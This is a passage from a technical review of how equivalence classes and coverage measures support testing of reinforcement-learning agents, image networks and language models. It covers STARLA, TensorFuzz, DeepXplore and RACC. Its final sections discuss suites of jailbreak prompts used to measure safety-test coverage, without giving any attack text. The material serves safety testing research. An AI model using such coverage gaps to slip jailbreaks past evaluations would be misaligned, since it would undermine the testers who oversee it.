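N is the number of classes and m is the number of actions. The bounds that use shares also assume that the sums differ by at most kε. The bound for rewards and transitions originally had (1 − γ)³ in the denominator. Abel credits Taïga and coauthors with the tighter version, which came after a mistake was found in the first proof.

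These bounds are loose. No policy can lose more than 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible value, so the first bound is uninformative once the tolerance ε reaches (1 − γ)/2. With γ = 0.99, values run from 0 to 100 and the tolerance must be below 0.005 for the bound to be informative. With a thousand classes and the same discount, the transition probabilities would have to match to within about five in a million, even if the rewards were identical.

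They also bound lost reward, which is the wrong quantity for a safety tester. In the six-state chain with the forgetful reward function, merging A1 with A2 loses no reward.

#### Why a tolerance does not make classes

Suppose three states have Q-values of 1.0, 1.8 and 2.6 for their only action, and the tolerance ε is 1. The first is within ε of the second, and the second of the third, but the first and third are 1.6 apart. "Within ε" is therefore not transitive, so it doesn't divide the states into classes. The tester can group the middle state with either neighbour, but the choice is arbitrary. Linking every pair within ε avoids that choice, but a long enough chain of small steps then connects states with very different Q-values. Finding the smallest model equivalent to the original within ε is also NP-hard, as Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) proved in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision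 Processes*, so there is probably no efficient method that always finds it.

Buckets avoid the problem. This method divides each Q-value by d, rounds up, and merges two states if they get the same whole number for every action. Being in the same bucket is transitive, so this always produces a partition. However, close values can fall on opposite sides of a bucket's edge. With d = 1, values of 0.99 and 1.01 fall into different buckets, while 0.01 and 0.99 share one. Each action can therefore split a cluster of similar states in two. Abel shows that, with m actions, the smallest partition made with buckets can have up to 2^m times as many classes as the best one made with a tolerance of the same size, or 1,024 times as many for ten actions.

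For a tester, the extra classes only require more tests. The mergers are more worrying. Bucket edges fall at multiples of d, so an agent's behaviour may change in the middle of a bucket. Suppose d = 1 and the two actions are left and right. A state with Q-values of 3.2 for left and 3.7 for right gets the pair (4, 4), and so does a state with 3.7 for left and 3.2 for right. An agent that picks the action with the higher value goes right in the first state and left in the second.

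### STARLA: classes from the agent's own Q-values

The best worked-out attempt to test agents with such classes is STARLA, which Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) present in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. It is built for agents that choose actions with a neural network trained to predict Q-values, and it puts states into buckets of size d, as above, using the Q-values the agent assigns. Zolfagharian and colleagues chose Q-values over the best action alone because Q-values are more precise, and over a model of the environment because Q-values represent "the agent's perception". They argue that a trained agent perceives two states as the same if it assigns them the same Q-values, so it makes sense for a test of that agent to do likewise.

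STARLA uses the classes to guide a search for episodes that contain faults, rather than trying to visit every class. It begins with random episodes and records which classes each one visits. It then trains a random forest, a standard classifier, on these records and on some episodes saved during the agent's training, to predict whether an episode contains a fault. Next, a genetic algorithm creates new episodes by cutting two episodes at states that share a class and joining the start of one to the end of the other. Occasionally it also alters a state slightly and lets the agent continue from there. It favours episodes with low reward, a high predicted chance of a fault, or actions the agent chose with low confidence. Finally, STARLA runs the promising episodes to check which ones actually fail.

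Zolfagharian and colleagues tried this on two small standard tasks. In Cart-Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it, and a fault occurs when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb the hill on the right, and a fault occurs when it crosses the border on the left. The data contained about 250,000 distinct states for Cart-Pole and 270,000 for Mountain Car. The choice of d had a large effect on the number of classes, and in Cart-Pole on the accuracy of the fault predictor as well:

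| Task | d | Classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 0.005 | 195,073 | 63% |
| Cart-Pole | 0.1 | 15,206 | 92% |
| Cart-Pole | 1 | 1,035 | 97% |
| Cart-Pole | 5 | 134 | 84% |
| Cart-Pole | 10 | 48 | 79% |
| Cart-Pole | 100 | 4 | 77% |
| Mountain Car | 0.005 | 256,826 | 79% |
| Mountain Car | 0.5 | 83,887 | 99% |
| Mountain Car | 500 | 93 | 99% |
| Mountain Car | 5,000 | 10 | 98% |
| Mountain Car | 10,000 | 9 | 93% |

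The low accuracies at the top of each list are no better than guessing. In the Cart-Pole data, 1,378 of the 2,111 episodes had no fault, so a predictor that always answered "no fault" would be right about 65 percent of the time. For Mountain Car, it would be right 80 percent of the time. The finest classes lose the least information, but almost every state has its own class, so the predictor has nothing to learn from. In Cart-Pole, accuracy rises as states merge, then falls once the classes combine states whose differences matter. The researchers chose d = 1 for Cart-Pole and d = 500 for Mountain Car.

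They then compared STARLA with random testing, giving both the same number of episodes. They counted the initial random episodes towards that number in one comparison but not in the other.

| Task | Initial episodes | Budget | Faults, STARLA | Faults, random | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | Free | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 | 32% |
| Cart-Pole | Counted | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 | 25% |
| Mountain Car | Free | 2,948 | 466 | 390 | 19% |
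| Mountain Car | Counted | 4,448 | 657 | 591 | 11% |

The differences are statistically significant. But random testing already found a fault in about a third of Cart-Pole episodes and 13 percent of Mountain Car episodes, and Zolfagharian and colleagues expect real agents to fail much less often. The comparison is also between the whole method and random testing, so it doesn't show how much the classes contributed.

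The search has a weakness in how it splices episodes. If the agent takes a different action from the one the spliced episode calls for, STARLA replaces the state the agent sees with the one from the episode and tries again. Zolfagharian and colleagues defend this on the grounds that the two states are usually similar. In Cart-Pole, 94 percent of such pairs had a cosine distance below 0.25. But cosine distance compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their size. A cart 1.2 units from the centre and one at 2.4, where the fault begins, are at distance zero if the second cart's other measurements are also double the first's.

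#### Does the agent's perception show what is safe?

Part of STARLA's reasoning is sound, because an agent that assigns exactly the same Q-values to two states takes the same action in both. The paper says that the agent selects the same action in all the states of a class, but this can fail because the Q-values are rounded. With d = 1, the two states above, with Q-values of 3.2 and 3.7 in opposite order, are in the same class, yet the agent takes a different action in each.

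A harder problem is that the theory is about Q*, the optimal values, while STARLA uses the values the agent has learned. The paper writes Q* for both. Suppose the agent has never learned that ice is slippery, so it assigns the same Q-values to a dry bend and an icy one and takes both at the same speed. The agent's fault is that it treats the two bends alike. Classes made from its Q-values also group them together, so a passing test on the dry bend would count for the icy one.

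Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, offers a way to keep the two problems apart. For an agent that learns in a merged version of a task, the error in its estimate of the optimal value is at most

(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ)

Learning error is how far the agent is from solving the merged task, and abstraction error is the distortion caused by merging, which a bisimulation metric bounds. Rosas compares the two errors to decide when to switch to finer classes during training. When the classes come from the agent's own estimates, as in STARLA, learning mistakes become mistakes in the classes, and there is no separate abstraction error to check.

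Even perfect Q-values could miss faults, because they measure expected reward. Zolfagharian and colleagues acknowledge that an episode with a fault can earn a high reward, since a car that ignores stop signs arrives sooner. They give this as a reason to add the fault predictor to the search, but the predictor's only input is which Q-value classes an episode visited.

Their own Cart-Pole set-up has the same flaw as the six-state chain. The agent gets a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up, and the episode ends if the pole falls too far or the cart leaves the track. Only leaving the track counts as a fault. A state ten steps from dropping the pole and a state ten steps from leaving the track lead to about the same future reward, so they can have the same Q-values, as G and H do.

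The predictor can still reach 97 percent because it uses all the classes an episode passes through, and the route to the edge of the track may differ from the route to a fallen pole long before the end. One of the rules that Zolfagharian and colleagues extracted predicts a fault when an episode visits two particular classes and avoids a third. In the two classes, the cart is near the right-hand border with the pole leaning sharply to the right, so the agent has to push the cart over the edge to catch the pole. In the third, the cart still has room to recover. They also found little variation in the physical measurements of states within each class their rules used. This is good evidence that the classes were meaningful in a task with four measurements, but it doesn't show that any single class was uniform.

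In Mountain Car, by contrast, the fault is crossing the left border, which ends the episode with the lowest reward, and the predictor remains 98 percent accurate with only ten classes. In Cart-Pole, where the reward doesn't distinguish a fault from an ordinary ending, accuracy is down to 84 percent even with 134 classes. The tasks differ in other ways too, but we would expect this pattern if value-based classes preserve only failures that affect the reward.

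### Language-model agents

A language-model agent rarely comes with a reward for each step. Its state is usually the whole conversation so far, and two runs seldom produce the same one. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, adapt the bisimulation metric to this setting by replacing the difference in reward with a disagreement between actions. A language model compares what the agent did in two runs. The score is 0 if each action implies the other, 1 if they contradict each other, and 0.5 otherwise. Calling the same tool with equivalent arguments counts as agreement. The distance U between two states is then

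U(s, s′) = expected disagreement now + γ × expected U between the next states

Running the agent many times from every state would be too expensive, so they train a small network to estimate U from paired runs.

They mainly use U to compare a state with itself. An ordinary metric always gives zero for this comparison, but U(s, s) measures how much two independent runs from the same conversation diverge. If U(s, s) is 0.1 and the comparisons are accurate, two runs contradict each other at the next action at most 10 percent of the time, and at least 80 percent of the agent's choices there amount to the same action. Distance zero can't serve as the test for belonging to a class, because a state in which the agent behaves randomly isn't at distance zero even from itself.

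Abichandani and colleagues then trained agents to reduce U, using small Qwen models and two tool-use benchmarks, ToolSandbox and τ²-bench. The variation between runs in how quickly the agent made progress fell by half for the 3-billion-parameter model on ToolSandbox, but rose by 14 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model on τ²-bench. They traced the rise to one task on which the trained agent failed more often, with its average progress dropping from 0.375 to 0.125. They acknowledge that the measure doesn't distinguish consistent failure from consistent success.

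That limitation is more serious for a tester who uses the distance to group conversations. A reward function contains somebody's judgement of what is good, however incomplete, but this distance only compares the agent's own behaviour across conversations. If an agent always replies "Yes, that dose is safe" and stops, the distance between a question about a safe dose and one about a dangerous dose is zero.

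## Turning a network's activations into classes

A model may reply "Yes, that dose is safe" to both a question about a safe dose and a question about a dangerous one, but it computes different activations for the two questions. Classes based on activations can therefore separate inputs that would fall into the same class if grouped by behaviour. But activations are long lists of continuous numbers, so the tester has to decide which numbers to use and how to divide them into classes.

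### Choosing a layer and a token

Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, describe a tool that randomly changes inputs to look for ones that make a network misbehave. It uses activations to judge whether a changed input has put the network in a new state. Odena and Goodfellow leave the choice of layer to experiment, and often got good results from the logits, which are the network's final scores for each possible output, or from the layer just before them. Classes based on logits are close to classes based on the output, so a truck that the vehicle detector missed will probably share a class with empty roads. An earlier layer may separate the truck from the empty roads, but it will also separate images that differ only in ways that don't matter, such as the colour of the sky.

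For a language model, the tester also has to choose which token's vector to use. Most language models are decoder-only transformers, in which the vector at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. "How do I dispose of old paint?" and "How do I dispose of a body?" therefore have the same vector at the word "of" in every layer. The last token is the natural choice, since its vector can reflect the whole prompt and the model uses it to predict the first token of the reply.

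The tester can also pool the vectors from all positions into one. An average gives every token equal weight, so a ten-token harmful request in a 1,000-token document makes up only 1 percent of the average. Taking each neuron's highest value across positions preserves a brief, strong signal but loses its place in the text. Joining all the vectors end to end keeps all the values, but prompts of different lengths then produce lists of different lengths, which the tester can't compare directly.

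### Dividing the activations into cells

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, use a picture of a clown to explain why ordinary tests miss failures. Suppose that an image network has one neuron that responds to red things and another that responds to noses, and that it mistakes a face with a red nose for a car. Random tests will seldom reveal the mistake, because few photographs show red noses. To compare four ways of measuring coverage, add a neuron for wheels and suppose that four images produce these outputs:

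| Image | Red | Nose | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary face | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Clown | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second red car | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, and Tian and colleagues later applied it to driving networks. The measure counts a neuron as activated if its output exceeds a threshold for at least one test. With a threshold of 0.5, the first red car activates the red and wheel neurons, and the ordinary face activates the nose neuron. Those two images reach 100 percent coverage, so the measure gives a tester no reason to add the clown, even though Pei and colleagues used that kind of picture to argue for neuron coverage.

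In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) tried to make the measure more demanding. Their k-multisection coverage divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training data into k equal sections, then measures the share of all these sections that the suite reaches. If each neuron in the example has a range from 0 to 1 and k is 4, there are twelve sections, and the first two images cover six. The clown still adds nothing, because each of its three outputs falls in a section that another image already covered. The second red car does add a section, because it is slightly less red than the first.

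Both measures count one neuron at a time. An image can cover several of their targets at once, so the targets aren't equivalence classes. To get a partition, the tester has to group inputs by a combination of neurons. Ma and colleagues do this with top-k patterns, which record the k most active neurons in each layer. Apart from ties, every input has exactly one pattern. With k = 2, both cars have the pattern red and wheel, while the clown has a new one, red and nose.

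TensorFuzz compares whole vectors instead. It keeps an input if the input's vector is more than L away from the nearest vector already in the collection, where L is a tolerance the tester chooses. The clown is 0.71 from the ordinary face and farther from the red car, so it counts as new when L is 0.5. The second red car is only 0.22 from the first, so it doesn't. Raising L to 1 would exclude the clown, and lowering it to 0.2 would add the second car.

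| Measure | Red car and face | Clown adds | Second red car adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | 3 of 3 neurons | Nothing | Nothing |
| k-multisection, k = 4 | 6 of 12 sections | Nothing | 1 section |
| Top-k patterns, k = 2 | 2 patterns | 1 pattern | Nothing |
| Distance, L = 0.5 | 2 inputs kept | 1 input | Nothing |

#### How fast the combinations grow

Measures that combine neurons can detect the clown, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. If each neuron is either on or off, three neurons have 8 combinations and twenty have over a million. LeNet-1, a small network for reading handwritten digits, has 52 neurons by Ma and colleagues' count, which makes about 4.5 × 10^15 combinations. Many may be impossible, but nobody has a list of the possible ones, so the tester can't calculate what share of them a test suite has covered.

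Counting each neuron separately avoids this growth by ignoring combinations. With k sections per neuron, as few as k inputs might cover every section of every neuron, however many neurons there are. As a compromise, DeepCT, a method covered in the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), counts combinations within small groups of neurons from the same layer. If the groups are pairs and each neuron is on or off, a layer of 100 neurons has 19,800 targets. Checking pairs would reveal that no test has a red nose, but it could miss some absent combinations of three features.

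Ma and colleagues' results show that patterns quickly stop being useful for shortening a test suite. On LeNet-1, a standard test set of 10,000 images produced 76 patterns with k = 1, or about 130 images per pattern. It produced 915 patterns with k = 2 and 3,716 with k = 3, the latter averaging fewer than three images per pattern. On VGG-19, an image classifier with about 16,000 neurons, 5,000 images produced 4,999 patterns even with k = 1, so running one image per pattern would remove only one test.

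### Almost every prompt has its own vector

The most cautious way to form classes is to group only prompts whose activations are identical. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that this would almost never put two prompts together, because any two different prompts have, with probability one, different final vectors at the last token. Their theorem covers decoder-only transformers with a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and real-analytic components, which are a kind of smooth function. It requires random starting weights from a continuous distribution, followed by a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

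To prove this, Nikolaou and colleagues take two different prompts and treat the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the model's weights. Because the model's components are real-analytic, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with zero volume, where random weights have no chance of landing. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. There are finitely many prompts up to the maximum length, so the result extends from one pair to all of them. They also show that a training step can't move a region of weights with positive volume into the zero-volume set, so training doesn't cause different prompts to share a vector.

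They then looked for collisions in real models by taking 100,000 prompts from collections of web text, encyclopedia articles and code, and comparing the last-token vectors of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons. No two vectors matched at any layer of any model. In a second test, they took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and extended each with every token in the vocabulary in turn. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. Their algorithm also recovered 100 prompts of twenty tokens each, without an error, from the vectors at every position in one layer of GPT-2 Small.

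There are exceptions. Each token enters the network as a vector called an embedding, and if two tokens have the same embedding, swapping one for the other doesn't change the activations. The theorem also treats activations as exact real numbers, while computers round them. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 2^65,536 possible values. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more prompts than that at a length of about 4,200 tokens, so some long prompts must share a vector. The searches suggest that a tester is very unlikely to come across such a pair.

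The theorem doesn't mean that each layer preserves everything. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers contain operations that map different inputs to the same output, so they aren't invertible for arbitrary inputs. In practice, they are invertible when the inputs are actual language.

Grouping prompts by identical activations therefore puts each prompt in its own class. Every such class is uniform, but running one test per class means testing every prompt. Odena and Goodfellow had already rejected exact matching for a similar reason, since almost any change to an input would count as new coverage. To reduce the number of tests, the tester has to treat some different activation vectors as the same.

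That decision has no natural scale. Nikolaou and colleagues report the distance between the closest two prompts in their collection at three depths of each model:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

A tolerance of 1 would merge at least two prompts in the last layer of Llama and none in the last layer of Phi-4-mini. A tolerance of 0.1 would merge some in Llama's first layer and none in its middle layer. Dividing by the typical distance between unrelated prompts would make the numbers easier to compare, but the tester would still have to choose a tolerance. Zolfagharian and colleagues chose their bucket width for STARLA by checking how well the classes predicted faults, which requires a tester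 to have many known faults already. Being "within the tolerance" also isn't transitive, so no tolerance produces classes without a further rule.

### Close vectors can lead to different answers

Suppose the tester picks a middle layer and groups prompts whose last-token vectors are close. Two questions about different doses of a medicine might both end with "Answer yes or no." At that layer, the last token's vector may mainly encode that the reply should be one word, while the information about the dose is in the vectors at earlier tokens. Later layers bring in the dose through attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different positions. The two prompts can then get different answers even though the tester grouped them together.

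An exact match would rule this out, because the prompts would almost certainly be the same. A near match doesn't rule it out, because the later layers compute the answer from all the positions and the tester has compared only one. Older recurrent networks, by contrast, read text one token at a time and carry forward a state of fixed size, so two prompts that lead to the same complete state get the same distribution of continuations. Odena and Goodfellow used the state after the end of the prompt when they tested a small recurrent language model. A tester who does the same with a transformer gets much less of the information the reply depends on.

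Comparing inputs by their last-layer vectors helps with the first token of the reply, because the model computes that token's probabilities from the final vector of the input's last token alone. If two such vectors are close enough, the probabilities are close too. But when "yes" and "no" are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which scores higher, and a model that always picks the top-scoring token will then give the two inputs opposite answers. The first token may also reveal little about the rest of the reply. For example, "I can help with that" and "I can't help with that" both begin with "I".

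Using the vectors from every position would include the missing information. But the lists would again differ in length and would contain far more numbers, so prompts would be less likely to be close to each other.

### Do these measures find faults?

Test suites with higher coverage might find more faults even if the coverage measure guarantees nothing about individual inputs. Most of the evidence on this comes from image classifiers.

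DeepXplore tests several networks trained for the same task. It changes an image step by step to make one network's output differ from the others' and to activate a neuron that no earlier test has activated. Pei and colleagues used it to find thousands of these differences in 15 networks. In one case, a driving network correctly turned left in a bright scene but turned right, into the guardrail, when the image was slightly darker.

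Neuron coverage's contribution is less clear. In three experiments on handwritten digits, Pei and colleagues ran the search with and without the coverage goal. Including it raised coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10 to 14 percent. They consider this worthwhile because the disagreements were more varied, and many near-identical failures can share one cause. However, they measured variety by how much each altered image differed from its starting image, and a large change doesn't necessarily expose a new cause.

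On average, two images of the same digit shared 74 of about 84 active neurons, while two images of different digits shared 46. This also supports the idea that activations reflect what is in the picture, but it doesn't show whether a badly written 8 that the network misclassifies activates different neurons from one it classifies correctly.

Ma and colleagues added 10,000 adversarial images, altered slightly to fool the network, to 10,000 ordinary test images for LeNet-4. This raised k-multisection coverage, with k = 10,000, from 39.7 to 52.3 percent. They take the increase as a sign that higher coverage may mean a better chance of finding defects. But adding images can never lower this kind of coverage, and the alterations may produce unusual activations whether or not they fool the network.

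TensorFuzz has the clearest results in favour of activation coverage. Odena and Goodfellow built a digit classifier with unsafe arithmetic so that rare inputs would produce an invalid number. TensorFuzz found such an input in all ten runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each. In another test, they gave each method 24 hours to make a small language model produce any of ten forbidden words. TensorFuzz found six and random search found one, although both made the model repeat itself.

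These experiments use coverage to guide a search, treating a new activation vector as a reason to keep exploring nearby. Using coverage to decide when to stop testing is harder to justify, because it assumes that untested inputs in regions already covered would pass. Coverage can help a search even if classes often contain both passing and failing inputs, as long as exploring new classes finds failures more often than chance.

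#### Coverage and faults in ordinary images

In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) asked whether suites of ordinary images with higher coverage contain more faults. They drew 60 random suites at each of several sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. To avoid counting the same problem many times, they clustered the images that a network got wrong and treated each cluster as one fault. They then calculated the correlation between a suite's coverage and the number of faults in it.

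Seven coverage measures were tested at five suite sizes on one network that classifies small colour photographs. Only 3 of the 35 correlations were statistically significant, and about two would be expected by chance. All three were for top-k neuron coverage, which counts the neurons that have ever been among the k most active in their layer. On LeNet-1, the correlation for a measure that counts unusually high or low outputs was −0.30 with suites of 100 images and +0.32 with suites of 200. Both were significant, so a tester who relied on that measure would draw opposite conclusions from the two sizes.

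Geometric diversity, which doesn't use the tested network, gave steadier results. A separate image network turns each picture into a list of features, and the measure is the squared volume of the shape that these lists span. The lists for two similar pictures point in nearly the same direction, so the second adds little volume. On LeNet-1, the measure's correlation with faults was between 0.28 and 0.39 at every size. This is still weak, but it came from a measure that should contain less information about the tested network than the network's own activations do.

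Random suites of the same size probably have similar coverage, which may make any correlation hard to detect. But the same problem applied to geometric diversity, which still showed a stronger correlation. Aghababaeyan and colleagues also cite studies that found a correlation between coverage and errors when suites included adversarial images, but not when all the images were natural. That would explain why Ma and colleagues' results looked more promising.

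Deliberately raising coverage can make a test suite worse. According to *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026), Harel-Canada and coauthors found in 2020 that raising coverage may produce less natural inputs and that coverage can correlate negatively with fault detection.

### What a coverage measure has to do

Kim and colleagues' paper is a critique of Neural Coverage, which Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) introduced in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* to fix the earlier measures. Yuan and colleagues object that thresholds and sections discard information about continuous outputs, and that counting neurons separately ignores how they vary together. Neural Coverage therefore measures how activations vary instead of dividing them into cells. For a neuron, it is the variance of its outputs across the suite. For a layer, it is the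 average size of the entries in the covariance matrix, which records how much each neuron varies and how each pair varies together. The network's score is the sum over its layers.

Kim and colleagues show that this score can fall when a tester adds tests. Suppose two inputs give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, so the variance is 100. Adding two inputs with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, even though the larger suite may find more faults.

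Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by ignoring tests that don't raise the score. The score then depends on the order of the tests. If the inputs at +5 and −5 come first, they raise the score from 0 to 25, and the inputs at +10 and −10 then raise it to 62.5. In the opposite order, the score reaches 100 and the inputs at +5 and −5 don't count. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times and compared the highest and lowest scores. The largest gap was 10.42 percent, for a classifier of general photographs. On a simpler data set, the gaps ranged from 0.84 to 4.22 percent.

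The score also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to judge what share of the work is complete or when to stop. Although it is supposed to represent every layer, the last layer contributed more than 89 percent of the total in all the networks that Kim and colleagues examined. They recommend reporting each layer separately.

They conclude that a coverage measure should never fall when the suite grows, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a known upper limit. A fixed partition has all three properties, as long as the tester knows how many classes there are. TensorFuzz's distance rule depends on the order of the tests. Suppose three inputs lie at 0, 0.4 and 0.8 on a line and L is 0.5. If the tool processes them in that order, it keeps the first and the third. If it processes the middle one first, it keeps only that one, because both of the others are within 0.5 of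 it.

If the tester forms clusters from the test suite's own activations, every cluster contains a test, so coverage is 100 percent whatever the suite leaves out. To make the percentage informative, the tester has to form the clusters from a separate, broader collection of inputs before choosing the suite.

#### More variety need not mean more coverage

Yuan and colleagues judged coverage measures partly by whether they ranked test suites in the expected order. They assumed that 10,000 real images should score higher than 10,000 noisy copies of 100 images, because the real ones are more diverse. Kim and colleagues reply that diversity depends on how a tester measures it. Noisy copies that look identical to a person may produce quite different activations. A suite can also be very diverse and still have low coverage if it contains many kinds of rare cases but omits ordinary ones.

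Yuan and colleagues made a similar assumption about faults when they expected a set of images they had altered without changing the network's answers to score lower than the full set of ordinary images. Kim and colleagues tested the idea with 101 deliberately faulty versions of a network. Altered images of this kind exposed 46 of them, and the ordinary test set exposed 44. The difference is small, but it shows that the altered images weren't useless. In safety testing, a set of jailbreaks that all exploit one weakness could similarly have low coverage and still contain the most serious failures anyone has found.

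### If most neurons have one job

Pei and colleagues defend neuron coverage by citing evidence that each neuron tends to extract its own feature, though they acknowledge that one can't always match a neuron to a particular object. Yuan and colleagues reject the premise, arguing that neurons in a layer are highly entangled and that a neuron below the threshold can still affect the answer.

If Pei and colleagues are right, a tester can easily interpret a gap in coverage without training a sparse autoencoder. For example, if no prompt in a suite activates a neuron whose function concerns medicine doses, the tester knows what kind of prompt to add. However, the definition of coverage might have to change, because a single threshold above zero records only positive outputs. A neuron with one function when its output is positive and another when it is negative would need two coverage targets, one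 for each sign.

Clearer targets would still not be equivalence classes. A test suite might activate a neuron for doses with one prompt and a neuron for children with another, but contain no prompt about a child's dose. Questions about a safe dose and a dangerous dose could also both activate the dose neuron, so a correct answer to the first wouldn't show that the model answers the second correctly.

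## Measuring and reducing safety test suites for language models

Many coverage measures for image classifiers are impractical to compute for a language model. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, identified five measures that testers could still use. They ruled out k-multisection coverage, for example, because it needs the range of every neuron's output over the training data, and storing the activations for only 8,000 queries took 5.2 terabytes.

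To compare them, Zhou and colleagues started with a suite of 1,500 ordinary questions. They then added either 500 paraphrases of questions already in the suite or 500 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They reasoned that a good measure should rise very little for the paraphrases and a lot for the jailbreaks. These are the average increases in the attention layers of four models:

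| Measure | 500 paraphrases added | 500 jailbreaks added |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3.2% | 15.2% |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 7.5% | 17.4% |
| Top-k patterns, k = 1 | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| TensorFuzz distance | 24.1% | 45.9% |
| Neural Coverage | 2.8% | 44.0% |

Nearly every prompt had its own top-k pattern, as nearly every image did on VGG-19, so the number of patterns was in effect a count of prompts and rose by a third in both cases.

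Zhou and colleagues preferred the first two measures, which gave the most consistent results across models. But jailbreaks also raised coverage in the two of the four models that had no safety training. In Pythia-12B, one of those two, neuron coverage rose by 24 percent, more than in either safety-trained model. Zhou and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks often contain unusual templates and instructions. If so, coverage may be rising because the text is unfamiliar, whether or not it makes the model misbehave.

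Wei and colleagues ran the reverse comparison, adding harmless prompts to a suite of harmful ones. The same five measures rose by an average of 21.56 percent on SORRY-Bench. Neuron coverage seems to increase with any prompt that differs from the rest of the suite. This makes it a poor guide for safety testers, who could raise the score by adding harmless prompts.

### How RACC works

Wei and colleagues instead propose Representation-Aware Coverage Criteria (RACC). They wanted a measure that increases when a test suite gains successful jailbreaks, but not when it gains rewordings or harmless prompts.

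The tester starts with a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over the categories of harm to be tested. The tester runs each prompt through the model and records the model's activations at layers 15 to 18, around the middle of a 32-layer model. The tester then does the remaining steps separately for each layer and averages the four results.

At each layer, the 100 prompts give 100 vectors, each with thousands of numbers. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which these vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. RACC keeps the first 64. The score of a prompt x on direction j is

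f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − μ₀)

where h(x) is the prompt's activation vector, v_j is the direction and μ₀ is the average vector of the calibration set. Each prompt is now a list of 64 scores. Finally, a clustering algorithm sorts the calibration prompts into 32 clusters by their scores, about three prompts to a cluster, and the tester saves the centre of each.

The tester can now measure any suite against these directions and clusters. Three of the six criteria are:

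Feature coverage = (directions on which at least one prompt scores above 5) / 64

Pair coverage = (pairs of directions on which a single prompt scores above 2.5 on both) / 2,016

Cluster coverage = (clusters whose centre is the nearest one to at least one prompt) / 32

The 2,016 is the number of pairs that 64 directions can form. Of the other three criteria, one counts the directions that are among the two strongest for at least one prompt. Another divides each direction's range into ten sections and counts the sections that the prompts reach. The last counts the clusters with at least one prompt more than 8 units from the centre.

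These criteria have the properties that Kim and colleagues asked for, including a known maximum. But only the clusters divide the inputs into equivalence classes, since every prompt has exactly one nearest centre. As few as 32 prompts could cover every cluster. Wei and colleagues didn't check whether the prompts in a cluster pass or fail together, so their results don't justify testing only one prompt per cluster.

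#### What the directions measure

The calibration set contains only harmful prompts, and the formula subtracts their average, which removes whatever they all have in common. The 64 directions therefore describe how harmful prompts differ from each other, which is largely by topic. Wei and colleagues looked at the prompts with the highest scores on five of the directions and found themes such as deception, workplace harassment, weapons and self-harm.

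A harmless prompt on one of these topics can also score highly. Wei and colleagues looked for the prompt that raised each criterion the most. For pair coverage, it was a question about how the assistant protects user data from hackers. The question scored above 2.5 on 24 directions, so it alone covered 276 pairs, or 14 percent of the total. It came from a collection of toxic prompts, but a model would do nothing wrong by answering it.

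### How RACC scores different suites

Wei and colleagues tested RACC on three 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5. They used two collections of harmful prompts, SORRY-Bench and the toxic part of OR-Bench, which has thousands of prompts in ten categories. For each collection, they built a plain suite of direct harmful requests and changed it in several ways. The table shows how much coverage rose or fell compared with the plain suite, averaged over the three models. "Neuron" is the average of the five older measures.

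| Change to the plain suite | RACC, SORRY-Bench | Neuron, SORRY-Bench | RACC, OR-Bench | Neuron, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add more harmful prompts | +5.82% | +8.75% | +11.02% | +7.90% |
| Add rewordings | +1.74% | +7.77% | +6.74% | +21.65% |
| Add harmless prompts | +0.76% | +21.56% | +2.68% | +43.26% |
| Add successful attacks | +7.67% | +9.60% | +17.89% | +12.89% |
| Replace some with rewordings | −7.00% | −0.60% | −8.34% | +6.73% |
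| Replace some with harmless prompts | −4.90% | +16.76% | −9.57% | +30.35% |
| Replace some with successful attacks | +3.32% | +1.58% | +11.28% | +0.70% |

RACC is clearly better than the neuron criteria at ignoring ordinary harmless prompts, but the average for those criteria hides large differences among them. On SORRY-Bench, adding harmless prompts raised top-k pattern coverage by 41 percent but neuron coverage by only 0.56 percent, because the suite had already activated about 99 percent of the neurons before they were added.

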